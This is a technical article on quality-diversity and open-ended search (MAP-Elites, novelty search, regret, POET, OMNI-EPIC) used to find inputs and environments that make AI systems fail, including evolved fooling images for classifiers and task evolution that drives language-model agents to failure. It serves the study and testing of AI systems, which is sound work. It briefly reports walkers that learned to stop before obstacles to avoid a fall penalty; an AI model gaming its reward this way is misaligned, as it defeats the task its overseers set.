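# Quality-diversity and open-ended search for inputs and environments that make AI systems fail

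## Searching for many failures instead of one

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a collection of solutions instead of only the best one found. The solutions should all score well and differ from each other in ways the user chooses beforehand. The methods come from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions through repeated random mutation and selection, and early users applied them to problems such as finding many different robot bodies that all move fast. Testers of AI systems now use them to find many different ways to make a system fail. Each solution is then an input or an environment, and a higher score means the system did worse.

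The usual alternative is worst-case search, which keeps only the input with the highest failure score. That may be enough to learn how severe failures can be, but it is less useful for repairing the system. For example, a robot that crashes hardest on a dark staircase may also crash, a little less hard, in a crowded room, and a search that reports only the staircase gives the developers no reason to check the room.

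The wider search might find no more kinds of failure than a simpler search would with the same effort. Users also choose how solutions must differ, so they may only be steering the search toward failures they already had in mind.

### What a failure search consists of

A failure search needs a system under test, such as a robot controller, an image classifier or a language model. It also needs a space $X$ of inputs or environments to try on that system, such as images, prompts or room layouts, and a way to score the outcome. The score may come from a simulator that counts collisions or from a judge (a person, a program or another model) that rates what the system did. The score for an input $x$ is called its fitness, $f(x)$. This term from evolutionary biology can be slightly confusing here, because high fitness means that the tested system did badly.

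Finally, the tester has a budget, the number of trials they can run, which can be very small. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) ran a quality-diversity search on a physical robot arm with 640 trials per run. Searches of this kind usually treat the system as a black box, feeding it an input and getting back a score with no information about the reason for that score.

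Worst-case search then solves a single problem:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x)$$

Quality-diversity search adds a descriptor function $d$, which sums up each $x$ in a few features. For every value $z$ of the descriptor, the aim is to find the highest-scoring $x$ that has that value:

$$x_z = \arg\max_{x \in X,\ d(x) = z} f(x)$$

*Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (2022) states the problem in this form and requires a solution only where $z$ is achievable, since some combinations of features may not exist. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same aim to finding faults in a fixed policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions).

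Descriptors usually vary continuously, so meeting the aim exactly would require infinitely many solutions. The common remedy, which *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) traces to the MAP-Elites algorithm, is to divide the descriptor space into a finite number of cells and look for the best solution in each. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) explains that running a separate worst-case search for each cell would be wasteful, because a candidate's descriptor is unknown until its trial is over, and a search devoted to one cell would discard every candidate that landed in another, even if it was the best found there.

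### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is the standard quality-diversity algorithm. It stores solutions in an archive, a grid in which each cell holds at most one solution, called that cell's elite. The algorithm first scores a batch of random candidates and keeps the best one in each cell they reach. It then repeats four steps until the budget runs out.

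1. Pick one of the filled cells at random, each with the same chance, and copy its elite.
2. Mutate the copy, that is, change it in some random way.
3. Try the mutant on the system and record both its fitness and its descriptor.
4. Go to the cell that matches the descriptor. If the cell is empty, or if its elite has a lower fitness, put the mutant there. Otherwise discard the mutant.

In this example with invented numbers, the system is a simulated delivery robot that has to cross a room, and each $x$ is a room layout. Fitness is the severity of the robot's worst collision, from 0 to 100. The descriptor has two features, each in three bands: the number of obstacles (few is 0 to 3, some is 4 to 6, many is 7 to 9) and the distance the robot drives (short is under 10 metres, medium is 10 to 20, long is over 20). The distance depends on what the robot does, so the tester learns it only by running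 the simulation.

| Trial | Layout | Obstacles | Distance | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, random | 2 | 6 m | 10 | Cell few/short is empty; A goes in |
| 2 | B, random | 5 | 14 m | 40 | Cell some/medium is empty; B goes in |
| 3 | C, mutant of B | 6 | 15 m | 70 | Same cell as B, higher fitness; C replaces B |
| 4 | D, mutant of A | 2 | 24 m | 30 | Cell few/long is empty; D goes in |
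| 5 | E, mutant of C | 6 | 13 m | 55 | Same cell as C, lower fitness; the algorithm discards E |
| 6 | F, mutant of D | 4 | 26 m | 80 | Cell some/long is empty; F goes in |

After six trials the archive looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few obstacles** | A, 10 | empty | D, 30 |
| **Some obstacles** | empty | C, 70 | F, 80 |
| **Many obstacles** | empty | empty | empty |

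Layout E caused a worse collision than A or D, but the algorithm dropped E and kept the other two because it compares each layout only with others in the same cell. If C made the robot hit a table and E made it hit a glass door, the record no longer includes the glass door collision, because the grid has no feature that distinguishes the two.

Layout D had a fitness of only 30, so a worst-case search that kept only its best layout so far would have kept C and discarded D. But F, the worst collision of all, is a mutant of D. A solution is called a stepping stone when mutating it leads to something better elsewhere in the grid. The invented numbers guarantee this effect here, but Mouret and Clune observed it in a search over small neural networks. Most elites in that search descended from parents in nearby parts of the grid, though the full ancestry of the four elites they traced extended far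 across it.

The archive may never fill up. Mouret and Clune give two reasons: no $x$ may exist for a cell (a simulated body of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible), or one may exist that the search fails to find. A tester cannot tell from an empty cell alone whether the robot has no failure of that type or the search missed it, and the two cases call for very different responses.

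### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. In the example it is 4 out of 9, or 44%. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines it this way. Mouret and Clune instead divide by the number of cells that can be filled, so if no layout could combine many obstacles with a long drive, their figure would be 4 out of 8.

In a failure search, coverage also depends on what counts as a failure. Layout A fills a cell, but a collision of severity 10 is hardly a failure. If only a severity of 50 or more counts, two of the nine cells hold failures, so coverage of failures is 22%. Coverage depends on the size of the cells too. Splitting each band in half gives 36 cells, and the same four layouts fill at most four of them, or 11%.

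The QD-score combines breadth and quality in one number. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as the sum, over all $t$ cells, of the highest fitness found in each, where an empty cell counts as zero:

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

For the delivery robot this gives 10 + 30 + 70 + 80 = 190, out of a possible 900. The sum makes sense only if fitness cannot be negative, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the score. The third figure that papers usually report is maximum fitness, which is 80 here. It is the only one of the three that a worst-case search tries to raise.

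An archive can have full coverage and still have a low score. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on a maze task with 1,024 cells, where a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most runs ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three of the twenty ended at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs had filled every cell, but many of the cells held robots that had driven around inside a dead end near the start.

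Some researchers use additional criteria. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) calls for solutions that are spread evenly over the descriptor space as well as covering it. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports both coverage and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours from how similar the solutions are to one another. Because the Vendi score needs no grid, it doesn't depend on cell size, but it still depends on which features are chosen for the descriptor.

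### Novelty search

Novelty search is older than MAP-Elites and more radical: it rewards only difference from what the search has found before, and ignores fitness. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measure the novelty of a candidate $x$ as its average distance, in behaviour, to its $k$ nearest neighbours $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ among the current population and an archive of earlier finds:

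$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

With $k = 2$ and neighbours at distances 1 and 3, the novelty is their average, 2. Candidates with high novelty become parents, and the most novel enter the archive, which records where the search has been. Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze with many dead ends close to the goal, using a robot's final position as its behaviour. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal. The same evolutionary algorithm did so in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal, and random selection did so in 4 of 40.

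Novelty search needs a bounded world, however. With two of the maze's outer walls removed, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The results also depended on how behaviour was described. When the only description was a robot's fitness score, novelty search solved the original maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places can be equally far from the goal and so get the same score.

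A tester can use novelty search to collect varied behaviours and then check which are failures. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* likens pure novelty search to the search for inputs that trigger faults. The risk is that most of the novel behaviours will be harmless.

### Raw failure and regret

So far, fitness has meant how badly the system did. This measure fails when the search can produce impossible levels, where a level is one concrete setting of an environment, such as one maze layout. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem using mazes. An adversary that is rewarded when the agent's return is low can get the most reward by building mazes whose goal nobody can reach. These mazes get the highest possible failure score, but we learn nothing about the agent from them.

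Regret corrects for this. It is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the tested policy gets there. For a level $\theta$ and a policy $\pi$ with return $U_\theta(\pi)$:

$$\text{regret}_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi)$$

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In one maze, walls block every path to the goal. In another, the agent has to take a long detour and reaches the goal in three runs out of ten.

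| Level | Return of the tested policy | Best achievable return | Raw failure (1 − return) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ranking the mazes by raw failure puts the walled-off maze first, while ranking them by regret puts it last and the detour first, because a better agent would have succeeded on the detour. A worst-case search on raw failure would return the useless walled-off maze. A MAP-Elites archive on raw failure could also go wrong, by filling many cells with impossible mazes of different types and still reporting a high QD-score.

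Nobody knows the "best achievable return" for most levels. Dennis and colleagues, who use regret as a training objective, estimate it by training a second agent alongside the first and subtracting the first agent's average return from the second agent's best return over several attempts. This estimate can be too low or too high. If the second agent fails on a solvable level, the level looks impossible and its estimated regret is too low. If the level involves luck, two equally good agents that each succeed half the time will show a regret of about 0.5, because the estimate uses the second agent's best attempt but the first agent's average.

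*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that even exact regret can stay high on levels where the agent already does as well as its limited view allows. The maximum in the formula includes policies that may suit only that level, while the agent has to choose its moves from what it can see. High regret is therefore good evidence that the level is solvable, but weaker evidence that the agent could do better.

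### MAP-Elites and the fooling images

MAP-Elites developed directly from novelty search with local competition, a 2011 algorithm that rewards candidates for novelty and for outperforming the candidates most similar to them in behaviour. Mouret and Clune replaced this shifting set of neighbours with fixed cells, which made the algorithm much simpler. They presented it as a way of "illuminating" a search space by showing how good a solution can be at each combination of features. They did not design it to find failures, and they tested it on small neural networks, simulated soft robots and the physical arm.

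The results already showed that searching more broadly can produce weaker solutions in individual cells. On the neural networks, over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on every measure, including the quality of the single best network. Random sampling came second on coverage, so it is a useful baseline for claims about diversity. On the soft robots, MAP-Elites covered far more of the grid, but its best robot was not significantly faster than those of the conventional algorithms. Within the cells each run filled, MAP-Elites robots also fell further short of the best known for those cells than the conventional algorithms' robots did, probably because the conventional algorithms concentrated the same number of trials on far fewer cells. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft, with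 some runs still unfinished, and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions from the data.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) had already used MAP-Elites to evolve images that classifiers mislabeled. It appeared in December 2014, four months before that draft. Its main target was AlexNet, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The archive had one cell per class, and an image's fitness in a cell was the classifier's confidence that the image belonged to that class. In standard MAP-Elites a candidate competes for only one cell, but here each mutant competed in all 1,000 and could take over any cell where it beat the champion.

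The classifier's confidence depended heavily on how the images could vary. When each pixel mutated independently, the images looked like television static, and after 20,000 generations the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs, and many images exceeded 99.99%. People would not recognise the objects in these images, but once told the class, they can often see what the classifier responded to, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Repeated runs found different patterns for the same class, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that one network can be fooled in many ways.

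Nguyen and colleagues report, without showing the data, that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, so MAP-Elites mainly let them cover 1,000 classes with less computation. Their fitness function measured the classifier's confidence, not whether it was wrong, and they had hoped the images would be recognisable. Some of them, such as the strawberry, bagel and computer keyboard, do resemble their classes, and the classifier labelled those correctly. A person therefore had to look through the archive to identify the errors.

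Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the classifiers by retraining them with the fooling images as an extra class. This did not help a network that classifies handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, with fooling images making up a quarter of the training set, evolution still found new ones at 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet classifier, one round cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

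## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with the walkers

The searches described so far hold the tested system fixed and vary its inputs or environment. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) varies both the system and its environment. It generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains walkers on them in the same run. POET is designed to train agents rather than test them, but like a failure search, it has to decide which of endlessly many possible environments are worth keeping.

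The walker moves in two dimensions and has a motor in each hip and knee. A small neural network takes in readings from ten distance sensors and 14 measurements of the walker's body, and sets the four motors. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 points for a fall, which ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

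### The loop

POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one agent (the network that controls the walker). It starts with a single pair (flat ground and a random network), then repeats three tasks.

1. Make new courses. At intervals, POET picks out the courses whose own agent scores at least 200, which usually means that the agent gets to the end. It copies these courses and changes their numbers at random until it has 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
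2. Train every agent on its own course. The training method is evolution strategies (ES), which tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the original toward the copies that did well.
3. Attempt transfers. At intervals, POET tries each agent on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If the best of these candidates outscores the agent already on the course, a copy of it takes over.

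Most of the 512 children never join the list. A child can join only if it meets the minimal criterion, which is that its agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. The idea comes from an earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, in which a maze survives only if some current agent can solve it. POET also accepts a course that no agent can solve yet, provided that an agent makes some progress on it. It can even accept a course on which the agent scores 250, although that score already counts as solved.

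POET then ranks the remaining children by novelty. It uses the novelty search formula, with five neighbours from all current and past courses, but compares the numbers that describe the courses rather than the walkers' behaviour. Going down the ranking, POET tries the other agents on each child, rechecks the minimal criterion in case the course is trivial for one of them, and admits children until it reaches a quota. When the list is full, POET removes the oldest pairs.

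The paper describes the ranking inconsistently. Its supplement gives the procedure above, which favours unfamiliar courses. In its main text, the children with the lowest scores enter first when too many pass the criterion, which favours hard courses. It is therefore unclear how much of POET's variety comes from the novelty measure.

### A flat course and its descendants

In one run, the agent on the original flat course learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a child of this course with small stumps, where the agent started with the same crouching gait and often stumbled. Over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this agent back to the flat parent course, where it replaced the crouching agent and developed a faster gait that wasted less energy. Wang and colleagues also trained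 the crouching agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfers. It reached a score of 309 and never stood up, while the upright gait reached 349 with the same amount of computation.

Both scores are well above 230, so testing only whether the agent solved the flat course would not have revealed the crouching gait's weakness, which showed up on the stumps.

The child with small stumps is one generation away from flat ground, and the hardest courses are much further away. Wang and colleagues call a course challenging if it meets one of three conditions (stumps up to at least 2.4, gaps up to at least 6.0, roughness of at least 4.5), very challenging if it meets two, and extremely challenging if it meets all three. The first mutation that adds gaps allows widths up to 0.8, and each later one can raise the limit by 0.4, so an extremely challenging course is at least fourteen generations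 from flat ground. At each generation, the parent's agent had to score 200 before its course could produce the next one. After creating a course, POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if very challenging and 2,178 if extremely challenging.

### Comparisons with simpler training

Wang and colleagues first compared POET with direct optimisation. They took three courses that POET had made and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and used ES to train new agents on each from scratch. They made five attempts per course, with up to 16,000 training steps each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6 respectively. These agents had learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first difficult obstacle, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

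The second comparison was with a hand-built curriculum. The agent started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the obstacles grew by random steps toward those of a target course that POET had solved. There were 18 targets from three POET runs, with five attempts at each. Agents trained on the curriculum often managed the challenging targets but fell well short of the very challenging and extremely challenging ones. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its line of ancestors. That budget is fair to the line, but it leaves out the training of all the other pairs in the run, which supplied candidates for transfer.

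Both comparisons use courses that POET had already solved. They are good evidence that POET solves courses that simpler training doesn't, but they do not show that it could solve a course someone else had picked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET does not guarantee this.

The test without transfers is easier to interpret because it changes only one part of the algorithm. Three runs with transfers disabled solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they solved covered significantly less of the space of possible courses.

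Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, got a more mixed result when they let the walker's leg sizes evolve along with its controller. They compared POET with a hand-built curriculum that cycled quickly through flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs, and made each obstacle harder as the walkers improved. POET produced more varied bodies. On 50 courses that none of the walkers had seen, POET's walkers did better on flat ground and the curriculum's did better in the hardest category. This suggests that varied training courses don't guarantee a robust walker, but the result may not hold for longer runs, because POET had a fairly small budget and had not reached very difficult courses.

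### What Enhanced POET changed

The original novelty measure works only for courses described by the same few numbers. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced it with one based on how agents perform, called PATA-EC (Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization). POET runs every current and past agent on a course, clips very low and very high scores to fixed limits, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. Here is an example with invented scores for three agents:

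| Course | Runner | Shuffler | High-stepper | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 270 | 240 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 280 | 250 | 210 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 90 | 60 | 180 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |

The slope looks different from flat ground, but the agents rank in the same order on both, so the distance between the two is 0. The high-stepper does best on the stumps, and their distance from flat ground is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.22$. In the original terrain, PATA-EC led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made measure, but took about 82% more computation.

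Clipping makes PATA-EC less useful for testing. If every agent fails outright on two courses, all the scores are clipped to the lower limit and the agents tie on both. PATA-EC then cannot distinguish the courses, even if the agents fail on them for quite different reasons.

The second change was a stricter transfer test. In the original version, a transferred agent could replace the current agent if it scored higher either immediately or after one training step, and about half of all replacement attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues suspected that many of them succeeded because of lucky scores. In the new version, the transferred agent has to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores both before and after the training step, and POET skips the training step if the agent fails the first test. The replacement rate fell to 22%, and POET reached the same levels of difficulty with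 about 80% as much computation.

The third change was to generate the terrain with a small network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to the network, so the ground can take on almost any shape. The same kind of network produced the patterned fooling images.

Wang and colleagues also proposed tracking whether a run is still producing anything new by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents the run has produced so far, and if some agent eventually solves it. Over 60,000 iterations, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000, because its small set of obstacles ran out of new combinations. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost linearly, slowing slightly after 30,000. ANNECS suits a system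 that is meant to keep learning, but it leaves out failures that no agent learns to overcome.

Wang and colleagues compared POET with simpler training on 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs. In 300 training runs, they tried ES and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both directly and with a curriculum that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height. Much as before, the simpler methods solved early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the late ones.

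### What an unsolved course means

POET gives a tester courses at the edge of what its agents can currently do, not the courses on which they do worst, because it discards any child course on which no agent scores at least 50. The walkers that stopped in front of the first big obstacle scored less than 40 at best, so POET would have discarded any child course on which its own agents did no better.

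The rule makes sense because a very low score may only mean that the course is impossible. A course that enters the list and stays unsolved may also be impossible, or the agent may need more training than it got before the course became the oldest on the list. An unsolved course is therefore not evidence of a defect in the agent.

Solved courses are more useful, provided the tester runs other agents on them. Wang and colleagues did this with the first 80 courses of one run. The agents were specialists that mostly failed on courses much newer than their own and had only limited success on older ones. All the agents have the same body and sensors, so a course that one agent solves must be passable for the others, and any agent that fails on it could have done better. Estimating regret with a second agent relies on the same reasoning, and two environment-design methods, PAIRED and ACCEL, build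 regret into the search.

Another difficulty is that POET's agents keep changing. The crouching walker that stumbled over small stumps was gone by iteration 1,175. To find the failures of a finished system, a tester would have to freeze that system and keep other agents to show which courses are solvable.

### Environments written by language models

Even with the richer terrain, POET can only make obstacle courses. A language model can write the program for a new environment, which removes this limit but makes it harder to decide which environments are worth keeping. *OMNI* (2023) used a language model to pick, from a very large set of possible tasks, those that seemed interesting enough to train on next. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

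*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environments as well. One model reads descriptions of similar earlier tasks, both solved and failed, and proposes a new one. Another writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. A further model call compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different. The system trains an agent on each remaining task. If the agent fails, a language model revises the environment and training starts again. If the agent still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the system archives the task as failed.

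So OMNI-EPIC keeps a record of failed tasks, which POET discards. In one run with a simulated wheeled robot, the agents solved 16 tasks and failed 6. When Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had succeeded, their judgments matched the automatic check 72.7% of the time, so some of the recorded failures may be successes. OMNI-EPIC also uses failures to decide what to avoid. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms left out the pushing. This makes sense for a curriculum, but a failure search should instead look for more failures in similar tasks.

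OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more of a grid of task descriptions than versions without the archive or without the judgement of interest. But all of these runs skipped training and assumed that the agent solved every task, so they measure how varied the tasks are, not how varied the failures would be.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) returned to worst-case search. A language model writes both the environments and the policies as Python code, for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated driving. In each round it writes several variants of the current environment, and the algorithm keeps the one on which the current mix of policies does worst. This rule would select impossible environments if the model wrote them, so the model is restricted to helper functions, prepared for each domain, that keep the environment feasible. The mix of policies is chosen for the best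 worst-case result over all the environments so far, which keeps old skills in use. On an unfamiliar driving map, the mix succeeded 71% of the time, against 62% for the latest policy alone, though these figures come from only two runs. The paper lists stronger diversity checks and the use of regret as future work.

*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to rule out impossible tasks. The tasks are for language models that work through a computer's command line. Starting from 500 existing tasks, other models make each one harder over successive generations by changing the scenario, requiring a rarer skill or adding steps. Every new task comes with a reference solution, and the system checks that this solution passes and an empty one fails. When the edits were large enough, the pass rates of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's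 Hy4 preview on these solvable tasks fell to zero within 15 generations.

A tester learns more from a failure on such a task than from an unsolved POET course, but the failure isn't conclusive. The instructions may omit something the reference solution depends on. Fan and colleagues found mismatches between instructions and checks in existing public tasks, and they added a separate quality review, partly by people, to catch such problems.

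Fan and colleagues avoid using the trained model's own failures to decide how the tasks should change, because they want tasks that stay hard for any model. A tester usually has one model in mind and wants exactly the failures that are particular to it. Their paper includes a definition that fits this purpose. If a step needs a skill that the model applies with probability $p_\theta$, while the skill's general frequency in such situations is $p_T$, the model's weakness on that skill is

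$$\max\left(0,\ \log \frac{p_T}{p_\theta}\right)$$

If a skill has a general frequency of 0.2 and the model applies it with probability 0.01, the weakness is $\log 20$, or about 3. The weakness would be 0 if the general frequency were also 0.01, however often the model fails.

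## Robot arms that share control with a person

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used MAP-Elites to vary the tested system's surroundings, including a simulated person. The system itself stayed fixed, unlike POET's walkers, which keep training. The paper tested programs for shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the program infers which object they want and helps the arm reach it.

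Researchers usually evaluate such programs with volunteers, who can try only a limited number of object arrangements. A simulator can try thousands, but searching for the worst case is not much help, because the worst case is a user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, which is easy to find and unlikely to happen. Fontaine and Nikolaidis asked more practical questions, such as how noisy the input can get before the arm fails, and how far apart two objects must be for the program to tell which one the user wants.

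### Two ways of sharing control

The first program they tested uses hindsight optimisation. It gives each object a probability of being the user's target and updates these probabilities with every joystick movement, assuming that the user steers more or less directly toward the target. Calculating the best help exactly would take too long, so the program approximates it by averaging the best motions toward each object, weighted by the probabilities.

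The second uses linear policy blending, which mixes the program's command with the user's in fixed proportions:

$$u = \alpha\, u_{\text{program}} + (1 - \alpha)\, u_{\text{user}}$$

Fontaine and Nikolaidis set $\alpha$ to 0.6. They ran their main experiments on hindsight optimisation, which was widely used and had worked reliably in their experience.

### What the search varied

Each scenario specifies the positions of two or three bottles on a 25 by 20 centimetre patch of table, and the behaviour of a simulated user trying to reach one of them. The user's ideal path is a straight line from the gripper to that bottle, with five evenly spaced waypoints. The search can shift each waypoint sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The user steers toward the next waypoint, and pushes harder the further away it is.

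Fitness is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle. The simulation stops after 10 seconds, so any scenario where the arm never reaches it scores 10.

The first descriptor is the distance between the target and the nearest other bottle. The second is the user's variation, which combines the five sideways shifts $d_1, \dots, d_5$:

$$\text{variation} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 + d_5^2}$$

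If two waypoints are off by 3 and 4 centimetres and the rest are exact, the variation is 5 centimetres. With 25 bands for distance and 100 for variation, the archive has 2,500 cells. One experiment replaced variation with an estimate of the user's rationality, meaning how consistently the inputs point at the target.

### MAP-Elites against sampling and optimisation

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with uniform random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation) and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that shifts its samples toward higher fitness. Each method tried 10,000 scenarios per run. The table gives coverage and QD-score, averaged over five runs.

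| Method | Distance and rationality, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 2 bottles | Distance and variation, 3 bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.3%; 3,464 | 48.4%; 7,782 | 41.9%; 7,586 |
| CMA-ES | 24.8%; 4,540 | 38.9%; 7,422 | 34.5%; 7,265 |
| MAP-Elites | 62.8%; 10,128 | 63.0%; 11,216 | 57.4%; 11,204 |

Random sampling covers little of the grid because sampling positions uniformly does not produce uniform distances. Two random bottles are usually a moderate distance apart, and five random shifts are rarely all close to zero or all close to the maximum. MAP-Elites reaches the edges by mutating scenarios already in the grid.

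With two bottles and variation as a descriptor, the average time in a filled cell (the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) was about 7.1 seconds for MAP-Elites, 7.6 for CMA-ES and 6.4 for random sampling. MAP-Elites therefore beat CMA-ES by filling more cells, while CMA-ES concentrated on a smaller region where the arm did worse. In a longer version of the study, *Evaluating Human–Robot Interaction Algorithms in Shared Autonomy via Quality Diversity Scenario Generation*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tested CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that steers its mutations toward whatever improves the archive most. CMA-ME beat random sampling and pure optimisation too.

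These figures don't show how many kinds of failure each method found. Many filled cells hold scenarios that the arm completed quickly, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis looked for the causes of failure only in the MAP-Elites archives. Random sampling might have exposed some of the same faults.

### What went wrong, and why

Some timeouts were predictable. When the user's input was very noisy, the program gave the wrong bottle a higher probability and the arm went to it.

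Fontaine and Nikolaidis were surprised to find timeouts even with a nearly perfect user. In these scenarios, one bottle stood close behind the other, and the user wanted the back one. The arm reached the front bottle on the way and stopped there, although the user kept steering toward the back one.

They traced this to two causes. The program infers the target from a cost function that is constant far from an object but falls linearly once the gripper is near. Being close to the front bottle therefore gave that bottle a much lower cost, and nearly all the probability shifted to it. The simulated user's commands also weaken near a waypoint, so the program's pull toward the front bottle cancelled them out. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the linear part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle, which confirmed that the task was possible. The arm also came free if the user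 pushed the joystick all the way, so a real user could always get the bottle eventually, but would have to push against the robot's assistance. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, reports that his group later used these failures to redesign the cost function.

Neither descriptor measures whether the bottles are lined up. The descriptors still helped reveal this failure, which nobody had thought of, because it filled cells where the designers expected the arm to succeed. But two bottles side by side and two in a column can fall in the same cell, so someone had to replay the scenarios to see the difference. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest making alignment a descriptor in a follow-up search.

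The comparison of the two programs used 20,000 generated scenarios in a different scene, with one bottle and one obstacle. A third descriptor recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle. Policy blending caused collisions even with a nearly perfect user. If the user steered around one side of the obstacle and the program around the other, each path was safe, but the mixture of the two ran into the obstacle. An earlier theoretical analysis had predicted this. Hindsight optimisation left the collision half of the archive almost empty, and the few collisions came from delays in the simulator. However, when the bottle was directly behind the obstacle, the arm sometimes moved back and forth until time ran out.

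Fitness was still the time taken, and a collision ended the run, so an early collision scored low. Without the collision descriptor, a slow but safe trip would have replaced it in its cell. The descriptor gave collisions their own cells, which kept them in the archive.

### Searching on predictions

A joystick scenario lasts a few seconds, but many shared tasks take much longer. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) studies a packaging task in which a person labels three boxes while a robot arm stamps them. The two can't work on the same box at once, so the robot infers which box the person is heading for and goes to another. Simulating one scenario takes a couple of minutes, so running 10,000 trials takes a long time.

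Their solution is a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a scenario without simulating it. The method repeats these steps:

1. A quality-diversity algorithm searches for scenarios, using the network's predictions of fitness and descriptors. The results go into a temporary archive.
2. The method picks some of these scenarios and repairs any that are physically impossible.
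3. The simulator runs them and records the true fitness and descriptors, along with where the person and the robot moved.
4. The scenarios go into the real archive according to their true values.
5. The network trains on all the simulated scenarios so far, and a new search begins with an empty temporary archive.

The network first predicts a map of the places the robot and the person will occupy, then uses that map and the scenario's parameters to predict the fitness and descriptors. Its early predictions are poor, but the search picks scenarios for which the network predicts extreme results, and simulating them corrects its errors.

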